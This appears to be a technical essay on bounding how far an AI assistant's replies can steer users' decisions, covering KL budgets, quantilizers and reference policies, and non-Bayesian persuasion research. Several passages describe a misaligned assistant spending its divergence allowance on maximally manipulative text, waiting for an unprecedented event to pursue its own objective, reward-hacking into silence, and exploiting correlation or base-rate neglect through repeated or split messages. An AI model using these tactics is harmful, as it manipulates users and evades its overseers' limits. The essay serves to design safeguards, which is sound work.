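*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) distinguishes repeated signals about one secret from signals about separate secrets. Its example is Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication, on a network of mobile devices. When devices move, routes break and the sender has to set up new ones, and each attempt leaks more information about the same sender.

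The distinction matters for min-capacity. Multiplying the column sums of independent experiments gives an upper limit on the column sum of the combined experiment. For ten 75% tests, this limit is 1.5^10, or about 57.7. If the tests concern ten separate facts, the combined column sum equals the limit, and the chance of guessing all ten facts correctly, starting from even odds on each, rises from 1 in 1,024 to 5.6%. If all ten tests concern the same yes-or-no fact, the combined column sum is only about 1.90, because it can never exceed the number of states, which is 2.

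To keep a ten-message conversation within a factor of 3, a designer could limit each message to a factor of 3^(1/10), or 1.116. A test with that likelihood ratio in both directions is right only 52.7% of the time.

Kazan and colleagues review an "advanced composition" theorem that can give a tighter bound if the designer accepts a small probability that it fails. For 1,000 messages with an ε of 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total ε of 10, or a factor of about 22,000. With a failure probability of one in a million, the theorem gives a total of about 1.76, or a factor of 5.8. The total is lower because many weak pieces of evidence partly cancel out. The theorem doesn't help with ten messages at a factor of 3 each, because its limit is then higher than the one from simple addition.

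Such budgets can grow large in practice. Saeidian and colleagues cite a finding that Apple's system used a small ε for each piece of data it collected, but that the total could reach 16 per day, which allows the odds to change by a factor of almost 9 million.

### Message length

Limiting the length of replies also limits min-capacity, but only very loosely. Mestel proved that a deterministic interactive system leaks at most the logarithm of the number of different outputs the other party could see, given how that party behaves. Randomising the replies cannot raise this limit, because no column maximum exceeds 1.

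A reply of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000^100 forms, so it can carry at most log₂(50,000^100), or about 1,560, bits of information. One bit is enough to tell the user whether the product suits them.

The cap also grows with every turn. Mestel proved that the total leakage from a deterministic system with finitely many internal states grows either logarithmically ("safe") or linearly ("dangerous") with the length of the interaction. It grows linearly if the system can choose freely between even two replies at every turn.

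The true min-capacity of an assistant's replies may be far below 1,560 bits, but a designer can't estimate it by sampling replies. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows almost in proportion to the number of possible messages. There are 50,000^100 possible messages here, so the designer has to derive the limit from the information that reaches the assistant, or from noise with a known distribution.

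## Bounds that need no assumption about how people reason

Most of the limits so far assume that the user knows the assistant's answering rule and applies Bayes' rule to it. We can drop both assumptions by treating the user as a channel that takes in a message and produces an action with some probability. This covers users who reason well or badly, follow a habit, or choose at random.

### The data-processing inequality

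Choose any action, such as buying, and let k(m) be the probability that the user takes it after reading message m. In state x, the user buys with probability

sum over m of P(m | x) × k(m).

The difference between two states x and x′ is therefore

sum over m of [P(m | x) − P(m | x′)] × k(m).

Since k(m) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the user always buys after messages that are more likely in x than in the other state and never buys after the others. The sum then equals the extra probability of those messages in x, which is the total variation distance between the two rows of the table. So no user's chance of buying can differ between the two states by more than that distance.

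This is an instance of the *data-processing inequality*. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) gives the general form, which covers a family of measures of difference, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The rows of the honest 75% test are 0.5 apart, so nobody who relies on it can buy suitable products more than 50 percentage points more often than unsuitable ones. This agrees with the earlier parallelogram of possible purchase patterns, which covered every way of using the test, including foolish ones. The argument requires the message to be the user's only information about the state. If the user has also read reviews, we have to count them as part of the message.

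Most people respond less sharply than the worst case. A person's *Dobrushin coefficient* is the largest distance between their action probabilities after any two messages. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) explains that this coefficient limits how much of a difference between distributions can pass through a channel. If a user's coefficient is 0.2, the 75% test can make their probability of buying differ by at most 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. But to use this bound, a designer would have to know how the user reacts to the most persuasive text the assistant could write.

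### A message that never varies

If the assistant tells everyone "It suits you", the two rows of its table are identical, so the inequality implies that users buy suitable and unsuitable products equally often. The trusting user from earlier, who took this reply for an honest test result, satisfies this by buying every time, but never buys when the assistant is silent.

The inequality limits how closely a person's actions can track the state, but a constant message can shift those actions by any amount in every state at once. A flattering paragraph or a false deadline can do this while conveying nothing about the product. A Bayesian user who knows the table would ignore a constant message.

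If the assistant always writes something, comparing it directly with silence gives no useful bound. The two have no output in common, so the distance between them is 1 and the inequality allows any change in behaviour.

### Comparing the assistant with a trusted policy

It is more useful to compare the assistant with a *reference policy*, a trusted way of answering that also produces text. In the proof above, we replace state x with "the assistant is running" and state x′ with "the reference is running". If the total variation distance between their transcript distributions is at most δ, any recipient's probability of taking any action differs by at most δ between the two cases.

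For example, if the reference reports the 75% test honestly, the user with a prior of 0.3 buys 40% of the time. An assistant within 0.05 of that reference can only move that rate to between 35% and 45%.

This limit also covers harm to people other than the user, which a likelihood-ratio bound does not. In the example of the polluting electricity supplier, each customer picks the polluter at most δ more often than they would with the reference.

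The guarantee requires that the user react to a given transcript in the same way whichever policy produced it. A Bayesian user who knows the policy doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the reference policy recommends every suitable product and 44% of unsuitable ones. A user with a prior of 0.3 who knows this is only 49.3% confident after a recommendation and never buys. If the assistant lowers the 44% to three-sevenths, recommendations fall from 60.8% of products to 60%, a change of 0.008. But if the user learns of the change, their confidence after a recommendation rises to 50%, and sales jump from 0 to 60% of products. The guarantee therefore applies to users who don't notice the switch from reference to assistant, and it may weaken as the assistant gains a reputation of its own.

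*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) reviews Blackwell's theorem for pairs of distributions. Suppose someone reads a transcript and has to guess whether the assistant's policy or the reference policy wrote it. For each rate of mistaking the reference's transcripts for the assistant's, there is a lowest achievable rate of making the opposite mistake. The *trade-off curve* plots the second rate against the first, and a lower curve means that the two policies are easier to tell apart. By the theorem, one pair's curve lies on or below another's exactly when some randomised procedure turns the first pair into the second.

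A user is such a procedure, turning transcripts into actions, so an observer can't tell which policy was running any better from the user's actions than from the transcripts. Conversely, some possible user could produce any pair of action distributions within the limits set by the curve, so no guarantee that holds for every user can be tighter than the curve.

Total variation distance and the highest likelihood ratio both summarize this curve, but relying on a summary can be misleading. Su describes a pair of normal distributions and a pair of biased coins. By every Rényi divergence of order above 1, the normal distributions are at least as far apart as the coins, but their total variation distance is smaller. A designer who ranked two assistants by those divergences could pick the one that leaves more room to change what people do.

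### Rare decisions and quantilizers

A cap on total variation distance gives poor protection against rare disasters. If users make some ruinous decision 0.1% of the time under the reference, a cap of 0.05 allows that rate to rise to 5.1%.

An assistant with the wrong objective will also use the whole allowance badly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a total variation cap, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the agent's own objective, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. For a persuasive assistant with a cap of 0.05, this would mean behaving normally in 95% of conversations and sending the most manipulative text it can find in the rest.

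A cap on the *density ratio* works better here. Suppose no output is more than 20 times as likely under the assistant as under the reference. The user's reaction to each output is the same in both cases, so every term in the formula for the probability of the bad decision is at most 20 times as large under the assistant, and so is their sum. A decision with a probability of 0.1% under the reference therefore has a probability of at most 2% under the assistant.

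Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the *quantilizer*, a type of AI agent built around this cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a 0.1-quantilizer, which ranks actions by how well they serve its objective, then picks at random from the top 10% of the reference distribution. Its expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's. The cap of 20 corresponds to a 0.05-quantilizer, which makes the top 5% of replies 20 times as likely and never gives the others. The essay *when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that, for a given cap on the density ratio, no other strategy scores higher on the agent's objective.

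The essay also points out that Taylor's setting has hidden costs but no hidden benefits. The guarantee fails if the reference's ordinary behaviour does good that the objective leaves out, because a quantilizer may stop doing it. In the shopping example, the reference might warn users about a defect in 10% of conversations. A quantilizer optimizing for sales can drop every warning without making any reply more than 20 times as likely. The cap also gives no protection for a common decision such as buying, which already has a probability of 40%. A second limit, preventing any reply from becoming less than a twentieth as likely, would keep warnings in at least 0.5% of conversations.

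*Best-of-n sampling* is a simple way to satisfy the upper cap. It draws n replies from the reference and sends the one with the highest score. A reply can be sent only if it is among the n drawn, so its probability of being sent is at most n times its probability under the reference.

### Kullback–Leibler budgets

Developers more often limit the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) from the reference. This is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over the assistant's own transcripts, measured in nats. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024, the leading language models were all trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, using a purely predictive model as the reference.

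*Pinsker's inequality* bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. For a model that writes one token at a time, the total KL is the expected sum of the per-token divergences. A limit of 0.001 nats per token therefore allows 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, which gives a bound of √0.25, or 0.5, on the distance. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.05, the total must be no more than 0.005 nats, or 0.00001 per token. Above 2 nats, the inequality gives no useful limit because the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance.

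We can get a sharper result by applying the data-processing inequality to the decision itself. The KL between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" under the two policies cannot exceed the KL between their transcripts. Solving for the largest probability that satisfies this gives the KL rows below:

| Limit on the difference from the reference | Decision with 0.1% under the reference | Decision with 40% under the reference |
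|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.05 | 5.1% | 45% |
| No output more than 20 times as likely | 2% | 100% |
| KL of 0.005 nats | 0.6% | 45% |
| KL of 0.5 nats | 12.7% | 88% |
| KL of 10 nats | 100% | 100% |

The measures protect different decisions, so a designer may want to use two of them. For best-of-n sampling, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL, which is about 2.05 nats for 20 replies. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound at that level, but the density-ratio cap still limits the probability of the rare decision to 2%. The true KL can be much lower than the upper limit, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows. For instance, if the reference always gives the same reply, the best of 20 is that reply and the KL is zero.

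These budgets are easier to estimate than min-capacity. A language model can compute the probability of any text it might write, so a developer can estimate KL by sampling transcripts and averaging the log ratios. If an assistant writes hidden reasoning before it replies, the probability of the reply alone is hard to compute, but a limit on the reasoning and the reply together also limits the reply, again by data processing. Sampling can miss a rare output with a very large ratio, so the program that chooses the reply has to enforce any strict cap.

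### When the user's replies feed back

In a conversation, each assistant message affects the user's reply, which affects the assistant's next message. To compare the assistant with the reference, we can run each with a copy of the same user. If the distributions of their next messages are within total variation distance δ after every history, we can couple their random choices so that they send the same message with probability at least 1 − δ. When the messages match, the two copies of the user reply identically. After n turns, the conversations are therefore identical with probability at least (1 − δ)^n.

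The user's replies therefore add nothing to the distance, but the bound grows quickly with the number of assistant turns. With δ at 0.01 per turn, any decision can shift by at most 9.6% after ten turns and 63% after a hundred. Density-ratio caps multiply across turns, so keeping ten turns within a factor of 20 requires a cap of about 1.35 on each.

The per-turn limit has to hold after every history, including those the reference would almost never reach, because the total that matters is an average over the conversations the assistant itself brings about. For example, an assistant might steer a lonely user into confiding in it. If the reference's logs contain hardly any such conversations, a developer who measures KL on those logs will miss what the assistant does in them.

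Oberman found that step-by-step checks miss messages that don't change the user's present action but make the user more likely to follow the next message. Applying the limit to the whole transcript fixes this. The limit must also cover multiple conversations, because users remember earlier ones.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, address the same problem in reinforcement learning. They penalise differences in the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of situations and actions over the whole interaction, instead of differences in single actions. They also replace KL with *chi-squared divergence*, the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1 under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an expected payoff can change by at most the square root of the product of the divergence and the payoff's variance under the reference. If the divergence over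 whole transcripts is 1, a decision's probability can rise from 0.1% to at most 3.3%.

Their method achieved higher true reward than penalties on single actions in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language model training. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), keeps the chi-squared measure and solves a max–min problem to find the policy with the best worst-case result. In both papers, a neural network trained to tell the policies apart can estimate the divergence. That estimate may be good enough for training, but it is not a certified upper limit on the divergence.

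### A reference that only imitates a trusted person

Nobody can write down the full policy of a trustworthy adviser, so developers train a model to imitate people and use that model as the reference. Cohen and colleagues argue that KL budgets are unreliable with such a reference.

Part of the trouble is that KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted adviser never invents a deadline, while the imitator does so once in a thousand conversations. The adviser's KL from the imitator is then very small, and an assistant that copies the imitator exactly has a KL of zero from it. But the assistant's KL from the adviser is infinite, because the assistant sometimes does what the adviser never would. Total variation distance does obey the triangle inequality, so if an assistant is within 0.05 of the imitator and the imitator is within 0.02 of the adviser, the assistant is within 0.07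 of the adviser. However, the designer would need to know that the 0.02 holds in situations where nobody has seen the adviser act.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more weight to shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that people will pursue the assistant's objective. Past data cannot distinguish the two. If the objective and the event are simple to describe, the twin's program is only slightly longer, so the imitator gives it significant weight relative to the original. An assistant can wait for the event and then act as the twin predicts, which adds only a small, fixed amount to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it continues.

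More training data barely helps. It rules out twins whose events have already occurred, but the complexity of the simplest future event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they fine-tuned the open language model Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The unmodified model served as both the student and the reference. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token episode, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the reference also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less consistently.

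In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the original model's transcript over the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time. Lengthening the episodes while keeping the same total KL budget did not make the silences less frequent, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL rather than KL per token.

The experiment's KL budget was small by the standards of model training but far too large to guarantee anything about a decision, so the result is not evidence against a budget of 0.005 nats. The theorem also concerns an idealised learner that no one can build, and the silent teacher confirms only part of the theorem's reasoning.

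Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still plausible hypothesis. With the leftover probability, it asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among them, a KL budget measured from this imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the trusted person. Computing the imitator exactly is intractable, and they had no practical approximation to test.

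### Who vouches for the reference

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set the cap, β, using outcomes recorded under the reference policy, whose average rate of harm they assume is acceptable. Wherever a new policy makes an output more than β times as likely as the reference does, they reduce its probability to β times the reference's, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. They reweight the recorded outcomes to estimate the capped policy's harm, and raise β until the estimate, with a safety margin, reaches the tolerance. The expected harm stays within the tolerance plus a term that is small if no single record has much effect on β.

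The method is attractive for advice because the records would already include how real people reacted, so no one would have to model their reasoning. But Prinster and colleagues tested it on choosing training data and designing sequences, not on advice to people. The guarantee also holds only on average over contexts, so it doesn't protect unusual users.

A group of models might be trustworthy even when no single model is known to be. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm for combining k models, at least s of which are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm draws a reply from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all k. If it has accepted nothing after R tries, it abstains. The risk of a harmful reply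 is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This result extends to degrees of harm, so we can define a reply's harm as the chance that a given user decides badly after reading it. For example, if s is 3, R is 20 and three of five models each lead to a bad decision 0.1% of the time, the algorithm leads to one at most 2% of the time, whatever the other two models do.

The algorithm abstains more often when the models overlap less. Their overlap is the average of the s lowest probabilities they assign to a reply, summed over all replies. With R = 20, the algorithm abstains 12% of the time if the overlap is 0.1 and 82% of the time if it is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. Neither version helps if the models all share a fault, such as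 flattering their users.

The same goes for a single reference that already persuades. If the reference were the promotional chatbot from the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an assistant within 0.01 of it would pass. That assistant could still lead up to 62.2% of users to a sponsored book, one percentage point more than the chatbot did. The experiment's search page would be a better standard, but its output looks nothing like a conversation, so the assistant's distance from it is 1.

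A designer can address this by measuring the reference's own effect on people. If a trial finds that the reference raises purchases by 3 percentage points compared with silence, any assistant within 0.05 of the reference raises them by at most 8 points among the same kind of people. One trial could then cover many versions of an assistant, as long as each is close to the reference. But the 3 points are an average, and the reference may affect some users far more.

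## Users who update incorrectly

Without a trusted reference policy, a designer may have to fall back on the likelihood-ratio bound, which assumes that the user applies Bayes' rule. In experiments, people often depart from this rule in systematic ways. If we know the form of an error, we can add it to the model and recalculate the limits.

### Beliefs as a function of the correct posterior

In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) study updating errors they call *systematic distortions*. In these, the user's belief after a message depends only on the Bayesian posterior and possibly the prior, not on anything else about the experiment. They prove that an updating rule has this form exactly when the user's belief depends only on the ratios between the message's probabilities in different states.

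A *conservative* user, for example, averages the correct posterior with the prior. With equal weights, our user with a prior of 0.3 moves to 0.43 instead of 0.5625 after a favourable result from the 75% test, and doesn't buy.

The economist David Grether proposed a more flexible rule. With two states, it sets the user's new odds to

(prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio of the message)^β.

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. If α is below 1, the user gives the prior too little weight, an error known as *base-rate neglect*. The user underreacts to evidence if β is below 1 and overreacts if it is above 1.

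The concave-envelope method still works if the assistant knows the distortion. The correct posteriors must average to the prior, however the user updates. We can therefore plot the chance of a sale, given the user's error, against the correct posterior and draw the envelope as before.

In a decision about whether to buy, the error simply moves the threshold. Let t′ be the lowest correct posterior at which the user buys. The chance of a sale is then at most the prior divided by t′. For the user with a prior of 0.3 and an assistant that knows the truth:

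| User's updating rule | Correct posterior at which the user buys | Highest possible sales | Change in user's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 60% | 0 |
| Conservative, equal weights | 0.70 | 43% | +0.17 |
| Underreaction, β = 1/2 | 0.70 | 43% | +0.17 |
| Overreaction, β = 2 | 0.40 | 76% | −0.16 |
| Base-rate neglect, α = 1/2 | 0.40 | 76% | −0.16 |
| No weight on the base rate, α = 0 | 0.30 | 100% | −0.40 |

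The conservative user does better than the Bayesian one, because the assistant can recommend fewer unsuitable products and still be believed. De Clippel and Zhang find the same effect in a model of a firm that supplies product information. A consumer with the right amount of bias against the product does as well as one who knows exactly what the product is worth to them.

But conservatism can also help the sender. In another of their examples, an employee, Abe, gathers information for a manager, who may assign Abe or his colleague Bob to a new venture. If the manager becomes very confident in the venture, Bob gets the job, so Abe must avoid providing evidence that is too strong. A slightly conservative manager needs stronger evidence to become that confident, so Abe can reveal more, and his payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30. De Clippel and Zhang prove that if two different distortions each map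 different posteriors to different beliefs, neither is better for the sender in every problem. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) concludes that an AI system trained on a single assumption about how people update is not guaranteed to persuade them optimally.

If the user is Bayesian, the assistant can merge all the messages that lead to a purchase into one, and the user will still buy. De Clippel and Zhang show that this can fail with three or more states if the user updates incorrectly. Suppose a product is equally likely to suit the user for work, to suit them for sport, or not to suit them at all, and the user buys if they are at least 75% sure that it suits them for something. The assistant says "good for work" or "good for sport" when that is true and picks one of the two at random when neither is. After either message, the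 correct probability that the product suits the user is two-thirds. But a user with β = 2 squares the likelihoods, becomes 80% sure after either message and always buys. If the assistant merged the two messages into "good for something", this user would stay at two-thirds and never buy.

### An honest test that makes the user worse off

Suppose the assistant honestly reports the 75% test to a user with a prior of 0.05. The user takes the prior into account until a message arrives, then considers only the test's accuracy.

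| | No message | After a favourable result | After an unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 0.05 | 0.136 | 0.017 |
| User's belief | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Without advice, the user never buys and is right 95% of the time, but following the test result lowers this to 75%. A favourable result raises their odds that the product is good from 1:19 to 3:1. This is a factor of 57, while the likelihood-ratio bound for a Bayesian is 3. Even an unfavourable result makes them five times as confident in the product.

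The assistant can also persuade this user to take a worse action than it could persuade a Bayesian to take under the same cap. Judged by the user's original beliefs, buying gives up 90% of the range of payoffs, while the limit for a Bayesian is 54%.

An assistant that wanted a sale wouldn't need a test, because any message that is equally likely in both states leaves this user at 0.5, which is high enough for them to buy. Such a message has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it satisfies every cap on informativeness.

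Upper limits on a user's payoff still hold when the user updates incorrectly, because no way of using a message does better than Bayes' rule. The data-processing inequality also holds. In this example, the user buys 75% of suitable products and 25% of unsuitable ones, exactly the difference of 0.5 that the inequality allows. But a user who updates incorrectly can be worse off with advice than without it.

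### When more information is worse than less

Evidence is safer for users who underreact to it than for users who overreact. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2024) cites earlier proofs that if a user's belief always lies between the prior and the correct posterior, receiving some evidence is never worse on average than receiving none. If the user overreacts, so that the correct posterior lies between the prior and the user's belief, the loss from receiving evidence can be arbitrarily large, depending on the decision problem.

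Blackwell's theorem requires more than this, because it compares any experiment with any garbling of it, not only with silence. Whitmeyer gives an example in which underreaction violates the theorem. In shopping terms, buying gains 20 if the product suits the user and loses 30 if it doesn't, so the user should buy if the probability that it suits them is at least 0.6. The user has a prior of 0.5 and always moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior.

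| Experiment | Correct posteriors | User's beliefs | User's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages | 0 (one-third of the time), 0.75 (two-thirds) | 0.25, 0.625 | 5 |
| Three messages | 0, 0.625, 0.875 (one-third each) | 0.25, 0.5625, 0.6875 | 4.58 |

The two-message experiment is a garbling of the three-message one, which splits the favourable message into a weaker and a stronger one. A Bayesian would buy after either favourable message and get 5 from both experiments. The conservative user buys after the merged message but not after the weaker one, and so misses some worthwhile purchases in the three-message experiment.

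Whitmeyer proved that more information can hurt the user under almost every systematic distortion of Bayes' rule. Suppose there are three or more states and the distortion is continuous, so that a tiny change in the correct posterior never makes the user's belief jump. Then, unless the user follows Bayes' rule or holds one fixed belief whatever they read, they would do better in some decision problem with a garbling of an experiment than with the experiment itself. The theorem doesn't establish how common such problems are or how much the user loses in them.

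With two states there are exceptions. A user may update correctly within some middle range of probabilities, such as 10% to 90%, and treat anything outside it as the nearest end of the range. More information never hurts this user, although they gain nothing from evidence that would only take a Bayesian from 92% to 97%. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Bayes = Blackwell, Almost*, shows that these exceptions disappear if the distortion must also be smooth, with no sudden change of slope. They also disappear if every real improvement in information must be strictly useful in at least one decision problem.

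These results depend on how we score information. In Whitmeyer's method, the user acts on their own belief, but we calculate the payoff with the correct probabilities. If we used the user's own belief for both, more information would count as better exactly when the distortion is affine, meaning that it preserves weighted averages, as conservatism does. In the example above, the conservative user would value the two-message experiment at 0.83 and the three-message one at 1.46, and so would prefer the three-message one, even though it serves them worse. Asking users which assistant helps them more could therefore give the wrong answer.

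A designer who knows the decision problem can accept a wider range of errors. Whitmeyer shows that, for a fixed problem, the errors that respect Blackwell's order are essentially those that make the user act like a Bayesian who overlooks some available options.

### Splitting the evidence into steps

A Bayesian user reaches the same final belief whether evidence arrives all at once or in pieces, so an assistant gains nothing by splitting it up. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) shows that this no longer holds when the user is conservative and treats their belief after each message as the prior for the next.

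If the conservative user has equal weights and a prior of 0.3, the assistant can sell at most 42.9% of the time with one message. In the other 57.1% of cases, the message proves that the product is unsuitable, but the user's belief only falls to 0.15. The assistant can then announce another test, which recommends every suitable product and 3.1% of unsuitable ones. A recommendation from this test raises the user's belief from 0.15 to exactly 0.5, so total sales rise to 44.6%, and the assistant can try again after each failure.

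Azrieli and Das study problems in which the user chooses between two actions and the sender always wants the same one. They prove that if the user is conservative, the sender can gain from splitting in every such problem. They also cover other users who never rule out a state and who come to accept any message they hear often enough. With these users, the sender gains in every problem exactly when the prior is always a weighted average of the beliefs that an experiment can produce.

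The sender can also repeat only the good news. In one of their examples, the prior is 0.5, the user gives the prior and the correct posterior equal weight, and the sender wants the user's belief to be as high as possible. No single experiment can raise the average belief above 0.5, but the sender can do so by revealing the truth once and then repeating it only if it is favourable. The user's belief ends at 0.25 in the bad state and approaches 1 in the good state, so the average approaches 0.625. A more elaborate strategy reaches 0.635.

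Steering remains limited even in an endless conversation. If the product is unsuitable, a Bayesian's average belief that it is suitable can't end up above the prior, and the same is true of a conservative user. The chance of a sale in that state is therefore at most the prior divided by the threshold. Even if the assistant sells every suitable product, total sales are at most

prior + (1 − prior) × prior / threshold.

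For our user this limit is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. Azrieli and Das get 62.5% in their version, where the prior is 0.25. They don't know the best strategy even in simple cases, so the true maximum may be lower. But the 72% limit is above the 60% for a Bayesian, so we can't assume that conservatism protects the user through a long conversation as it does against a single message.

Repetition can also help the user. Someone who gives the prior 80% of the weight won't buy after any single message, since even proof that the product is suitable only raises their belief from 0.3 to 0.44. Hearing the proof again raises it to 0.55, and they buy.

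Splitting information across messages is more dangerous when users neglect base rates. Kobayashi (2026) proves in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that, under mild conditions, timing never matters to the sender if and only if the updating rule is *divisible*, meaning that the user reaches the same belief whether they process messages together or one at a time. Grether's rule is divisible only if α is 1. If α is below 1, as it is with base-rate neglect, the sender in the courtroom example always does better with two steps than with one.

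An empty message moves the user's belief towards even odds. With α = 1/2, one empty message raises our user's belief from 0.3 to 0.40. With one more message, the assistant can sell at least 87% of the time, compared with 76% with a single message. Further empty messages bring the belief closer to 0.5 and raise the achievable sales rate towards 100%. The formula with the 72% limit doesn't apply to this user, because their belief drifts upwards even when the product is unsuitable.

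Both results assume that the user makes the error after every message. Azrieli and Das point out that if the user processes the whole conversation correctly and makes the error only once, at the end, the sender gains nothing by splitting.

### Copies that pass for independent evidence

A user can handle each message correctly and still go wrong by treating related messages as independent, which economists call *correlation neglect*. The user's belief then depends on how the evidence is divided into messages, so correlation neglect isn't a systematic distortion.

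Suppose a test is right 60% of the time, and the assistant reports one favourable result ten times in different words. Starting from even odds, a user who recognises the repetition becomes 60% sure. A user who mistakes the reports for ten independent tests multiplies their odds by 1.5 each time, for a total factor of 57.7, and becomes 98% sure.

*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) proves that a sender who knows the state and can send enough messages can lead a user who neglects correlation between the messages to any belief the sender chooses in each state, with probability approaching 1. This holds even though the user knows how accurate each message is by itself and the sender doesn't misrepresent that accuracy.

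Repetition isn't enough to convince the user of the opposite of the truth in both states. A message can only count as favourable if it is more likely when the product suits the user, so copies of it can mislead the user at most half the time. The sender has to mix messages that disagree. In an example with even prior odds, Levy and colleagues use ten messages that are each 60% accurate:

| State | One-third of the time | Two-thirds of the time |
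|---|---|---|
| Product suits | 10 favourable | 4 favourable, 6 unfavourable |
| Product does not suit | 10 unfavourable | 6 favourable, 4 unfavourable |

If the product suits the user, each message is favourable with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, as advertised. But two-thirds of the time the user counts six unfavourable messages against four favourable ones and ends up only 31% sure that the product is suitable. The reverse happens when the product is unsuitable. A Bayesian who knew the whole scheme would learn the truth every time, because no pattern of messages appears in both states. An auditor who checked the accuracy of each message separately would find nothing wrong.

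The assistant can steer this user towards a purchase with hardly any information. Suppose a test is favourable for 99% of suitable products and 98% of unsuitable ones, and the assistant sends 84 copies of each result. The user, who has a prior of 0.3 that the product is suitable, counts each copy as separate evidence and buys whenever the result is favourable, so sales reach 98%. Yet the whole conversation is only about 1% more likely to be favourable for a suitable product than for an unsuitable one.

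A designer can still protect a user with correlation neglect by counting every message as independent evidence, as the user does. The earlier total of e^(nε), for n messages each capped at e^ε, is the right limit for this user, though it is far too cautious for a Bayesian who hears one test result repeated. Capping each of ten messages at 1.116 therefore keeps both users within a factor of 3.

### Rebuilding the bounds

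We can adapt the likelihood-ratio bound similarly for some other errors. If a user follows Grether's rule with α = 1 and β no higher than 2, a cap of 3 on the likelihood ratio limits the change in their odds to a factor of 9, and the most their belief can move rises from 0.268 to 0.5. The limit on the loss from a change of action still holds, because its proof requires only that the user choose the best action given their own belief.

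Base-rate neglect is harder to deal with because its effect has no upper limit across users. If α is 0, an empty message multiplies a user's odds by 999 when their prior is 0.001. A designer would need to know both how extreme users' priors can be and how badly users neglect them.

We may know only that an error is small, for example that the user's belief is always within 0.05 of the correct posterior. De Clippel and Zhang calculate what a sender is guaranteed by assuming the worst belief for the sender within that margin. A designer who wants an upper limit can assume the best one instead. For our user, this puts the threshold between 0.45 and 0.55, so the assistant is guaranteed 54.5% of sales and can't exceed 66.7%.

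The same margin, δ, also limits the harm from updating incorrectly. If the user's belief is always within δ of the correct posterior in total variation distance, their average payoff is at most 2 × payoff range × δ below a Bayesian's. Since advice never hurts a Bayesian, the user also loses at most this much compared with getting no advice. With payoffs of 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1.

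*Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) studies users who sort probabilities into a few categories, such as "unlikely" and "probable", and adopt one typical belief for each. The worst loss such a user can suffer relative to a Bayesian increases with the size of their errors, which can be large. If our user treats every probability above 0.4 as 0.6, the assistant only has to raise the probability to 0.4, so it can sell 75% of the time.

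Other models put the error in the user's choice instead of the belief. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, allow the receiver to take any action whose expected payoff is close enough to the best. In the shopping example, a tolerance of 0.1 gives the same thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55. Yang and Zhang find efficient ways to calculate the sender's best strategy when there are few states or few actions, but prove that no efficient exact method exists in general unless P = NP. Chen and Lin found that in some problems the sender does very badly if the receiver's mistakes always go against it. A designer can't count on mistakes going against the assistant, because they may equally favour it.

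A bound can be easier to find when users choose partly at random. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2022) uses the *quantal response* model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. In a common version, the chance of buying is 1 / (1 + e^(−λg)), where g is the expected gain from buying and λ measures how sharply the user responds to it. With λ = 5, our user buys 12% of the time without advice, and an assistant that knows the truth can raise this to at most 38%.

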